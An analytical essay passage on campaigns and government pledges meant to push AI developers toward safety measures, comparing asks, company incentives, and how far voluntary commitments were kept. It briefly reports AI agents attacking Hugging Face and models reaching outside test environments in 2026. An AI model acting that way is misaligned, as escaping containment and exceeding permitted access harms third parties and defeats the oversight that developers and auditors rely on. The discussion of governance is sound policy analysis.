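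Advocates could make an ask more specific by adding requirements. The Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat, requires more space, enriched housing, humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and third-party verification. *Corporate Campaigns*, a report on how much advocates should ask for, points out that each extra requirement may help the animals more but also costs the company more and makes the campaign harder to explain. Extra detail doesn't help if advocates don't yet know what to require.

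Johnston's remedy for that situation comes from the pledges on chicken breeds. Those pledges set a deadline (2024) and named a certifier, G.A.P., that would decide the list of breeds later. An AI developer could similarly promise to test every new frontier model on whatever benchmarks a named body approves, and to publish the results. The promise would be specific enough to check, and more robust because that body could update the tests as models improved.

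This arrangement is risky for both sides, because the company doesn't know how expensive the standard will be and the advocates don't know whether it will be any good. They need a certifier they both trust, which may be hard to find in AI. Johnston thought government bodies could often do the job, but in 2023 he saw none that was ready. Nonprofits have conflicts of interest. Karnofsky says Anthropic has found it difficult to choose external reviewers because many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

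The remedy also works only for questions that research can answer in time. Scientists can raise different breeds of chicken and compare them. It is much less clear that anyone could say by a fixed date which tests would show that a very capable model is safe.

### The case against modest asks

Most of these criteria favour modest asks, but some advocates think that modest asks leave out what matters most. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including scaling up models responsibly, securing model weights, monitoring misuse and labelling AI-generated content. Nate Soares, who wrote most of MIRI's 2023 review of the request, thought that "most of these are fine asks", though he considered some of them minor. He also thought that important things were missing, above all independent assessments of how much risk each company was creating. He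 wanted a panel of actuaries to estimate the danger so that the public didn't have to rely on each company's assurance that it was being careful.

Soares thought none of the companies' policies was close to adequate. He also objected that companies kept building stronger systems by default, and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions under which they would stop. He would have preferred them to stay where they were by default and say what would justify going further. Even that would be second best, because he thinks any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI is unacceptably risky and the main goal should be an indefinite pause. If he is right, a company could grant all the government's requests and still make catastrophe likely by continuing to build stronger systems.

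Michael Dickens applies a similarly demanding test to legislation in a report that Rethink Priorities commissioned, though the views are his own. Ideally, he wants to be able to trace a causal path from a law's passage to human survival. He thinks there may be only a few years left, so advocates should seriously try to draft bills that would be enough on their own to prevent extinction. He favours a moratorium on frontier development, and says a law making companies' safety policies binding would be easy to advocate for but not strong enough.

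Karnofsky's reply is that marginal reductions in risk are worth having, and that he doesn't believe the world faces near-certain disaster unless safety measures become dramatically better. He describes the view that he rejects as a "logistic success curve". The simplest version is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that things go well and $x$ measures how good the world's safety measures are. On this curve, raising $x$ by one unit takes the chance of success from 50% to 73%, but from 1% only to 2.7%. Someone who thinks that the chance is currently 1% will therefore be unimpressed by small improvements. Getting from 1% to 50% takes an increase of 4.6 units.

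Even so, a pessimist has no reason to turn down an improvement that takes little effort, because an extra 1.7 percentage points is an enormous gain when the alternative is human extinction. The stronger objection is that advocates have limited time, and that a company may use a modest pledge to argue against stricter rules. There is little evidence on how often companies do this. Dickens briefly reviewed the history of regulation and had the impression that weak rules led to strong ones more often than not, but he found examples in both directions.

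The two sides agree on some asks. Soares thought that evaluations were at least harmless and might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. Independent risk assessment, which he considered the main omission from the British list, is close to what the evaluators requested in their September 2026 letter. Advocates of an indefinite pause and of steady improvement both have good reason to support it.

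### Three asks compared

The ratings below are illustrative. They run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), so a high rating for cost means the ask is cheap for the company.

| Criterion | Publish a safety framework | Give outside evaluators deep access | Pause alone at a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, if kept | 2 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Low cost to the company | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Achievability | 5 | 4 | 1 |
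| Robustness | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Specificity | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Outsiders can check it | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 10–13 |

A company can easily write and publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether it has done so. But a framework can have little substance, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company is following it. Karnofsky accepts that requiring a framework doesn't make it good. He hopes observers will compare what companies publish and embarrass those that do it badly.

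Deep access is a bigger burden on a company, because it exposes the company's secrets and takes up staff time. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access within weeks of promising it, so the ask is achievable. The evaluators' letter specifies what access should include, and evaluators who are free to publish can report a company that shuts them out. But access makes a model safer only if the company acts on the findings, and Stein-Perlman suspects external accountability may do little good if only one company accepts it.

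A pause by one company alone does badly on nearly every criterion except its possible effect on risk. The company could lose its place at the frontier, which is far more than a food business loses from a small rise in the price of eggs. Outsiders would notice a cancelled release but might not notice a training run that continued in secret. The threshold for pausing is also hard to define, because a company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

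The effect of slowing down or pausing on risk depends on what everyone else does. Karnofsky has argued that slowing down the more cautious developers, while others carry on, is worse than doing nothing. Soares shares this worry and asks what the plan is if leading companies decide they cannot proceed safely and small research groups are not far behind. On the other hand, a company that gave up a fortune to pause might persuade governments to stop everyone. A pause that took effect only if rivals also paused would be cheaper for the company, but Karnofsky thinks some rivals would see any pause as an opportunity to get ahead.

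The ranking also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the framework and deep access tie. If risk reduction counts for half of the total and the other five criteria share the rest equally, access scores 34, the framework 30, and the pause between 18 and 33. The pause's score depends on how rivals and governments would respond to it, so it could rank second or last.

Even this may underrate the pause, because a five-point scale can't score one ask more than five times as high as another. Suppose a pause that spread to every developer would reduce risk 50 times as much as evaluator access. The pause would then be the better ask as long as the chance that it is adopted, kept and copied was more than one-fiftieth of the chance that a company grants access and keeps to it. Anyone who believes those numbers should campaign for a pause despite its poor ratings, though probably not by asking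 one company to stop alone. Soares and Dickens direct their largest demands at governments, which could make every developer stop at once.

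## What makes a company agree

However well advocates choose an ask, the company still has to agree to it. Tyler Johnston, the animal campaigner who went on to found The Midas Project, thinks a company's decision usually comes down to comparing two costs. In his 2023 reply to Harris he gave a rule that amounts to

$$\text{agree if } C_{\text{resist}} \ge C_{\text{grant}}$$

where $C_{\text{resist}}$ is what the company expects to lose by withstanding the campaign and $C_{\text{grant}}$ is what it expects to lose by doing as the campaigners ask.

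A hypothetical restaurant chain that spends $10 million a year on eggs would pay an extra $1.5 million a year if it agreed to go cage-free and cage-free eggs cost 15% more. If it expects the campaign to cost it $3 million a year in lost sales, bad publicity and managers' time, it should agree, and it would accept a premium of up to 30%.

But if the campaign would do $3 million of damage once and then fade, a patient company would hold out, because the extra cost of the eggs passes that sum after two years. Campaigners therefore have good reason to insist that they won't stop until they win. When a distant deadline arrives, the company may find it cheapest to break its pledge, unless it expects the campaigners to return.

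Johnston calls the rule an oversimplification and says it is based on speculation about his own experience, not statistical analysis. It would also be hard to test, because the expected cost of resisting includes factors such as staff morale and future regulation, which outsiders can't measure. After the fact, anyone can therefore make the rule fit almost any decision. The rule is more useful for thinking about a campaign in advance.

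### When the cost has no ceiling

A restaurant chain can calculate the maximum cost of switching to cage-free eggs. Johnston doubted that an AI developer could do the same for a safeguard that slowed it down, because a developer that fell slightly behind might lose the whole market. He noted that Google went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, even though Google had over 90% of web search.

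Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A safeguard that investors expected to reduce the company's value by 1% would cost them $13 billion, more than 4,000 times the damage in the egg example. Johnston suspected that bad publicity has failed to slow the oil industry because so much money is at stake.

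Harris pointed out that even a short delay could badly hurt a company in a race, which made Johnston much less certain that campaigns would be too weak. Suppose staying at the frontier is worth $V$ to a company, the safeguard would reduce that value by a share $s$, and the campaign threatens a share $r$. The company agrees if $rV \ge sV$, or $r \ge s$, so its decision doesn't depend on the size of $V$.

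To win a safeguard, campaigners need to be able to set a company back about as much as the safeguard would. That seems feasible if they are asking the company to write and publish a policy, but very hard if the safeguard would delay every new model by three months, because few campaigns could credibly threaten to do that much damage.

### Ways to change the costs

When The Midas Project announced itself on the EA Forum, one commenter argued, much as Karnofsky does, that AI companies probably worry more about losing staff than about their public image. He added that they also fear new laws, and suggested that campaigners focus on employees, policymakers and investors. Johnston largely agreed.

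Employees have an advantage over outside campaigners because they are expensive to replace and can leave for a rival. But a worried employee may not know how many colleagues agree. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter on military AI whose signatories wanted staff at rival companies to know where the others stood, so that the government couldn't play the companies off against each other. Speaking out can also be risky. In an earlier letter, reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

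The commenter also doubted that campaigns could influence a company whose customers are other businesses. Johnston answered that animal advocates had done best with such companies, the caterers that supply hospitals and universities. One university can take a contract worth millions to another caterer, and it cares what its students think. He also cited a count of 586 animal welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the commenter agreed. Large buyers of AI could make similar demands. They clearly want models that don't leak their data, but they have less reason to press for preventing a catastrophe that would hit everyone else just as hard.

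Investors can attach conditions to their money, but this has become far too expensive for charities. Open Philanthropy's early $30 million for OpenAI came with a board seat, while the same sum is now about 0.002% of Anthropic's valuation. Shareholders might still influence companies through the courts. Johnston has suggested that a company that abandons a safety commitment could face claims that it misled investors or advertised deceptively, though he said he was no expert and had no examples. Anthropic's listing probably makes such claims more plausible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

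A bad reputation hurts a company mainly by making it harder to hire, sell and raise money, and an accident can damage a reputation faster than a campaign can. Johnston argues that a serious incident could do so much damage that even a company in a race has reason to be careful. He says that a race can also encourage companies to take risks, and that he hasn't heard a good argument for which effect is stronger in AI. The attack on Hugging Face is one case where an accident changed behaviour, at least for a while, and it is hard to name a pressure campaign that has achieved as much. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

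Expected regulation makes it cheaper for a company to agree to a request. If a safeguard costs $100 million and the company thinks there is a 60% chance that a law will soon require it, agreeing now adds only $40 million to its expected costs, plus whatever it loses by starting early. By late 2026, companies had more reason to expect such laws. Hashim and colleagues report that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a month before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A political fund opposing AI regulation, which had started with more than $100 million, had gone a quarter without a new donation.

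OpenAI had already begun to praise some regulation. In July, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a national standard (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). A company that expects rules has an interest in shaping them, so such statements are weak evidence of what it would do voluntarily.

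Sympathetic employees can make it easier for a company to agree by telling negotiators which version of an ask management might accept, or by finding a cheaper way to meet it. Johnston thinks that the leaders and staff of AI companies are unusually worried about the technology, and that profit alone is therefore a poor predictor of their behaviour.

### Negotiators and protesters

Under Johnston's rule, a confrontational group makes it harder for a company to refuse, and a moderate group can make it easier to agree by offering a workable plan and some credit for adopting it. A company that would ignore either group alone might agree when faced with both. The confrontational group may also make the moderate one look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect.

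The evidence for the effect is mixed. Johnston cites research suggesting that radical activism increases public support for moderate demands. He says some studies suggest the opposite, but he finds the supporting evidence stronger. Even the favourable studies, as he describes them, are about public opinion. That opinion would still have to influence a company's decision, and AI companies may be less sensitive to it than restaurants are.

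Johnston also thinks the effect depends on what the radicals attack. A group that demands an end to all animal farming may make cage-free eggs seem moderate, but in his experience, calling cage-free eggs a scam only strengthened the myth that the reform was meaningless. By the same reasoning, a demand for a global moratorium on AI could help someone negotiating for outside evaluators, while a claim that outside evaluation is a sham could make the negotiator's job harder. That claim might be true, though, and then the protesters would be right to make it.

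In 2023 Johnston found that the new AI protest groups made radical demands but used milder tactics than many animal campaigns. He himself served on the board of PauseAI while asking companies for modest policies.

### The Midas Project against Cognition

Johnston announced the campaign against Cognition on 13 June 2024. Cognition had raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a $2 billion valuation, and its product, Devin, was an agent that could browse the web and write and run code by itself. The Midas Project had emailed the company to ask about its safety policies and got no reply. It then publicly asked Cognition for an industry-standard safety policy based on evaluations, and invited supporters to sign a petition, share the campaign on social media, and email or call people with influence over the company.

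A commenter said that Cognition seemed to be building on other companies' models, and that it would make more sense to press the companies that train the largest ones. Johnston basically agreed that those companies were important, but he thought a bigger target would take more resources to beat. He wanted a company that had a risky product, was far behind on safety, and was too small to ignore him. Animal advocates had started the same way, getting local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's.

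It isn't clear whether Cognition ever agreed, or whether the campaign influenced it. Later that year Johnston wrote that The Midas Project's track record was no stronger than that of many of the charities competing with it for votes, and that most of the project's value was speculative.

The group has since moved on to bigger companies. The Midas Project reports that more than 10,000 people signed a joint open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about its planned restructuring. It also compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about how the company is run, and it grades the safety policies that companies promised at a summit in Seoul. Johnston separately made a tool for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the restructuring. He didn't expect them to block it, but hoped public scrutiny would improve the terms. Both offices had already opened investigations,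 so it would be hard to tell what effect the letters had.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest show of opinion by AI company employees was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement released on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. According to the statement, society may need the option to slow down, but competition discourages every company and country from doing so alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

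A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

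Both nonprofits have ties to effective altruism. The Stanford Review, a student publication hostile to the movement, reports that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. It also reports that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day, and Mowshowitz reprints their responses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. Neither endorsement committed the company to changing anything it was doing.

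The fact that more than 1,000 employees signed the statement does not show that they forced their employers to take a position. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, several of its co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and the attack on Hugging Face had also shaken Altman before the statement appeared.

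In a rough count quoted by Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each company by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest shares, were the two that endorsed the statement. This fits the idea that staff pressure worked, but it fits equally well with employees feeling freer to sign where their bosses already agreed.

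Meta's chief AI scientist signed the statement, but Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. That same week, he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatories, so the statement had the least support at a company that outsiders already find hard to influence.

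The Stanford Review makes the opposite mistake and treats a sequence of events as proof of a plan. It lists the attack, two bills in Congress, the employees' statement, an Anthropic researcher's resignation and Dario Amodei's September call to slow down, and concludes that effective altruists orchestrated a crisis. Its evidence shows that many of the people involved knew each other or shared funders, which would have made it easier to organise a letter quickly. The evidence doesn't show that the signatories or companies would otherwise have kept quiet.

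The statement probably had some effect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. An executive who privately favours a slowdown risks less by saying so after rivals' chief scientists have. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that so much agreement among bitter rivals was striking and should serve as a warning.

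That agreement was possible only because the statement required very little. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and objected that it played down the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he thinks a blunter text would have lost important signatories.

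In terms of Johnston's rule, the organisers avoided the cost that has no upper limit. They asked the government to fund a way to slow every developer at once, which would leave competitive positions roughly as they were. Endorsing that request costs a company little, so the endorsements are weak evidence of whether the same companies would accept a costly safeguard on their own.

### Looking safer and being safer

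Campaigns work largely through reputation, and Johnston warns that this can lead companies to do more "to look better, rather than doing more to be better". His example in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* is a campaign against responsible scaling policies that ran advertisements quoting AI leaders' admissions that things could go catastrophically wrong. He considers such openness useful because it encourages legislators and the public to take the problem seriously, but a chief executive who sees an honest remark used in an attack may say less next time. A company also has a reason not to publish a safety policy if a mediocre one would attract more criticism than none at all.

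Suppose two developers each run ten safety tests and fail three. One publishes all its results and the other publishes none. A campaigner who criticises only documented failures will criticise the first company three times and the second not at all, although their models are equally dangerous. This gives companies a reason to withhold results. The campaigner could remove that incentive by counting every unpublished result as a failure, so that the first company has three failures and the second has ten. The Midas Project did something close to this when it chose Cognition, which had published no safety policy, as a campaign target.

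Johnston recommends a balance of rewards and punishments. When Popeyes promised better conditions for chickens, Mercy For Animals commended it. Johnston doubts anyone there thought Popeyes had become blameless, but the praise showed the company and its competitors that progress would bring them some relief. If campaigners respond to every concession by demanding more, companies learn that conceding doesn't help.

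Other forum users disagreed. One argued that the public has a right to know what AI leaders believe, and that people would rightly ask why anyone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe is building the technology. Johnston had compared the situation to a repeated game in which campaigners should cooperate with a company while it behaves well. His critic, who mostly agreed with him, replied that the campaigners behind the advertisements wouldn't think the company was behaving well, because they consider every company scaling up unsafe models to be defecting already.

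Another commenter thought there was almost no risk of AI leaders going silent, since they wouldn't want to give up their influence over the debate. He wanted more praise and more criticism, perhaps from different organisations, and doubted that there could be too much pressure. After Johnston described the attacks on cage-free eggs, he withdrew his comment and agreed that it was better to praise a small improvement, or say nothing, and then push harder.

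Leaders have not stopped talking about the danger so far, so the optimist looks right on that narrow question. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a public warning in July 2026, after critics had spent years quoting such remarks against their companies.

Companies may still become warier of publishing evidence about their own models. Hashim and colleagues write that after Anthropic gave METR access, a report of dramatic acceleration at the company raised fears of imminent catastrophe. There was no comparable report about developers that had given nobody access. The reaction didn't deter every rival, since OpenAI published similar, though less alarming, evidence about itself within weeks.

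## Commitments made to governments, and how far they were kept

A president or prime minister can bring together the heads of the biggest AI companies, which no charity can do, and can hint at new laws if the companies refuse to cooperate. Governments have used this influence to win voluntary commitments in four main rounds since 2023. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments in any round.

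| Round | Companies | Main promise | Deadline | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | None | None |
| UK summit, November 2023 | 7 | Publish policies in nine areas | Before the summit | Anyone could read the policies |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | February 2025 | Companies' own public reports |
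| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None until December 2026 | Auditors and board committees chosen by each company |

Effective altruists influenced some of these rounds more than others, most visibly the one in Seoul, where governments asked companies for a kind of policy that METR had been promoting.

### The eight White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), the commitments were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional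 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They agreed to study AI's harms to society and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

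The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues came into force, so there was no deadline after which a promise could be called broken. The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. On a strict reading, a signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had no obligations. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

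Effective altruists' role in the pledge is unclear. Ben Buchanan, one of the pledge's authors, had previously worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy helped launch. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that Buchanan has also consulted for Anthropic. These connections don't show that the movement chose the commitments, and someone mainly worried about catastrophe would probably not have included watermarks or climate research.

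Buchanan told Sanger that he and his colleagues recognised in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough, and that Biden issued an executive order for this reason. Trump cancelled the order after he returned to office. He left the companies' commitments in place, but by then officials had little reason to ask about them.

### Scoring sixteen companies

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator.

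A company got a 1 if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside research didn't count. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

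For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the employees who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point. They had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a launch and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI got a zero because the researchers found no document showing that its team had such resources or authority, though it may have had them.

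OpenAI nevertheless came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average score in Wang and colleagues' published version was 52%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, had the six highest scores. That doesn't show that the forum helped, since its members are among the richest developers and build many of the models that the White House had in mind.

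The averages hide very large differences between indicators.

| Indicator | Companies that passed, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
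| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments they would probably have kept anyway, such as describing what their models can do, which a developer has to do to attract customers. All 16 companies met the forum commitment because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although it wasn't clear that anyone there shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

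Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. None earned all three available points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. The low scores are worrying because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. However, a careful company also has more reason to keep quiet about its security than about any other area.

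### Why 52% is not the share of promises kept

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could therefore keep most of its promises and still score badly. It could also score well without deserving to. Suppose a company keeps a share $k$ of its promises. It publishes convincing evidence for a share $d$ of those it keeps, and it gets credit for a share $f$ of those it doesn't keep. Its score is then

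$$\text{score} = kd + (1 - k)f$$

If companies document 60% of the promises they keep and get credit for 10% of those they break, a score of 52% means that they kept 84% of their promises. If the two figures are 90% and 30%, the same score means that they kept only 37%. These inputs are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so we can't tell from the study which result is closer to the truth.

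Some companies got credit they hadn't earned. The average score for watermarking was 92%, mainly because many of the companies didn't make models that produce images or audio and so passed automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

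The overall score is also a poor measure of danger because every indicator counts equally. Watermarking has four indicators and weight security has three, so a company could gain more by watermarking its content than by securing its model weights, which are its most dangerous files. An effective altruist would want weight security to count for more than watermarking.

Still, a second check offers some support for the general picture. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Both checks relied on what companies chose to reveal, so they could have missed the same things.

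Wang and colleagues suggest asking each company to report, six months after signing, what it did to meet each commitment. They particularly want to know what the company would have done without the commitment, which the 2023 text provided no way to find out. They also argue that governments should fit commitments to the company. It made little sense to ask companies that mostly use other people's models to protect model weights better.

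### Policies for the British summit

Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked the seven original White House signatories to publish their policies in nine areas. All seven did, which made this the most successful of the four rounds in terms of compliance. But the government had asked for descriptions of conduct and set no minimum standard, so companies could comply fully with policies that Gray and Soares found vague and inadequate.

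Outsiders did the checking, with MIRI reviewing the policies and academics led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge scoring them against the government's recommendations. A company that did badly in these comparisons lost only some reputation among the few people who read them.

The influence of EA-linked organisations is easier to trace here than in the July commitments. The government put responsible scaling first among its nine areas, and METR had published its case for responsible scaling policies weeks earlier. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy in September, so the government could ask every company for a policy that one of them already had.

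At the summit, companies also backed a plan for governments to test new models before release, but progress was slow. By May 2024, Google had given Britain's AI Safety Institute only a version of Gemini with safety training and filters switched on. Testers can use that version to learn how well the safeguards work, but they learn much less about what the model could do if somebody removed them. No other company was publicly known to be giving outside evaluators proper access before release.

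### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a third set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. The 16 signatories included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, and companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. They reaffirmed the 2023 list almost item by item. They also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

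Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is the strongest promise in any of the four rounds, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them, with input from governments "as appropriate".

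The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except for details that would increase risk or were too commercially sensitive to be worth revealing. They would explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", so a company with no outside involvement could comply by saying there was none.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had anything like such a framework when the commitments came out, and a company that had one didn't necessarily follow it. That month, OpenAI said it had evaluated its new model GPT-4o under its own framework and in line with its voluntary commitments, but it didn't publish the results at the time, or even the summary scorecard it had promised.

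By the Paris summit, roughly ten of the 16 had published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the last days before the deadline. Mistral AI and Zhipu were among those that had not published one. xAI said in its draft that it would produce a revised version within three months, but missed that date too. It published a final framework in August 2025.

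The round looks moderately successful by the number of frameworks published. The Midas Project also graded each company on the quality of its framework as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented, in a tracker that went online on the first day of the Paris summit. Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one opinionated view. He concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped.

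Many supporters expected companies to compete for talent and public trust by writing better frameworks than their rivals, but he was disappointed to see little urgency or rigour. Others hoped that companies would try out different safeguards so that regulators could later adopt the best. He was disappointed here too, because the frameworks claimed to manage risks but differed mostly in how vague they were.

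The Midas Project campaigns against these companies, which may incline it to grade them harshly. It also has some reason to be generous, because its campaigns for better frameworks are worth running only if the frameworks matter. Johnston's complaint about vagueness is at least easy to check against the documents. It also fits what had happened with the British policies, where nobody had specified how much detail was enough.

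METR's idea of a responsible scaling policy had spread from one company to about ten in under 18 months, with help from two governments. Few EA-linked requests have spread as quickly. Such a policy is supposed to change what a company does when its model becomes dangerous, but governments had asked only for a document, and writing one was the easiest way for the less enthusiastic signatories to comply.

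### Judging the whole company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rates companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies from A to F, using 35 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, no company got higher than a D.

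The top companies rank in much the same order as in Wang and colleagues' study, but OpenAI's results look very different. OpenAI could document 83% of what it had promised in 2023 and still look mediocre to experts judging whether its safeguards were good enough. Both results can be right, since the 2023 commitments didn't require much.

Expert grades have problems too. Another panel might grade more generously, and a company that fills in the questionnaire gives the experts more to reward. The institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, although it left the grading to outsiders. The grades are a year old and predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they are better for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is today.

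### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

The accord has four layers, quoted in full in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

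1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
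4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The emphasis on hacking reflects the summer's events. Three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside a test environment, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. The signatories left open who the auditors would be and what they would test.

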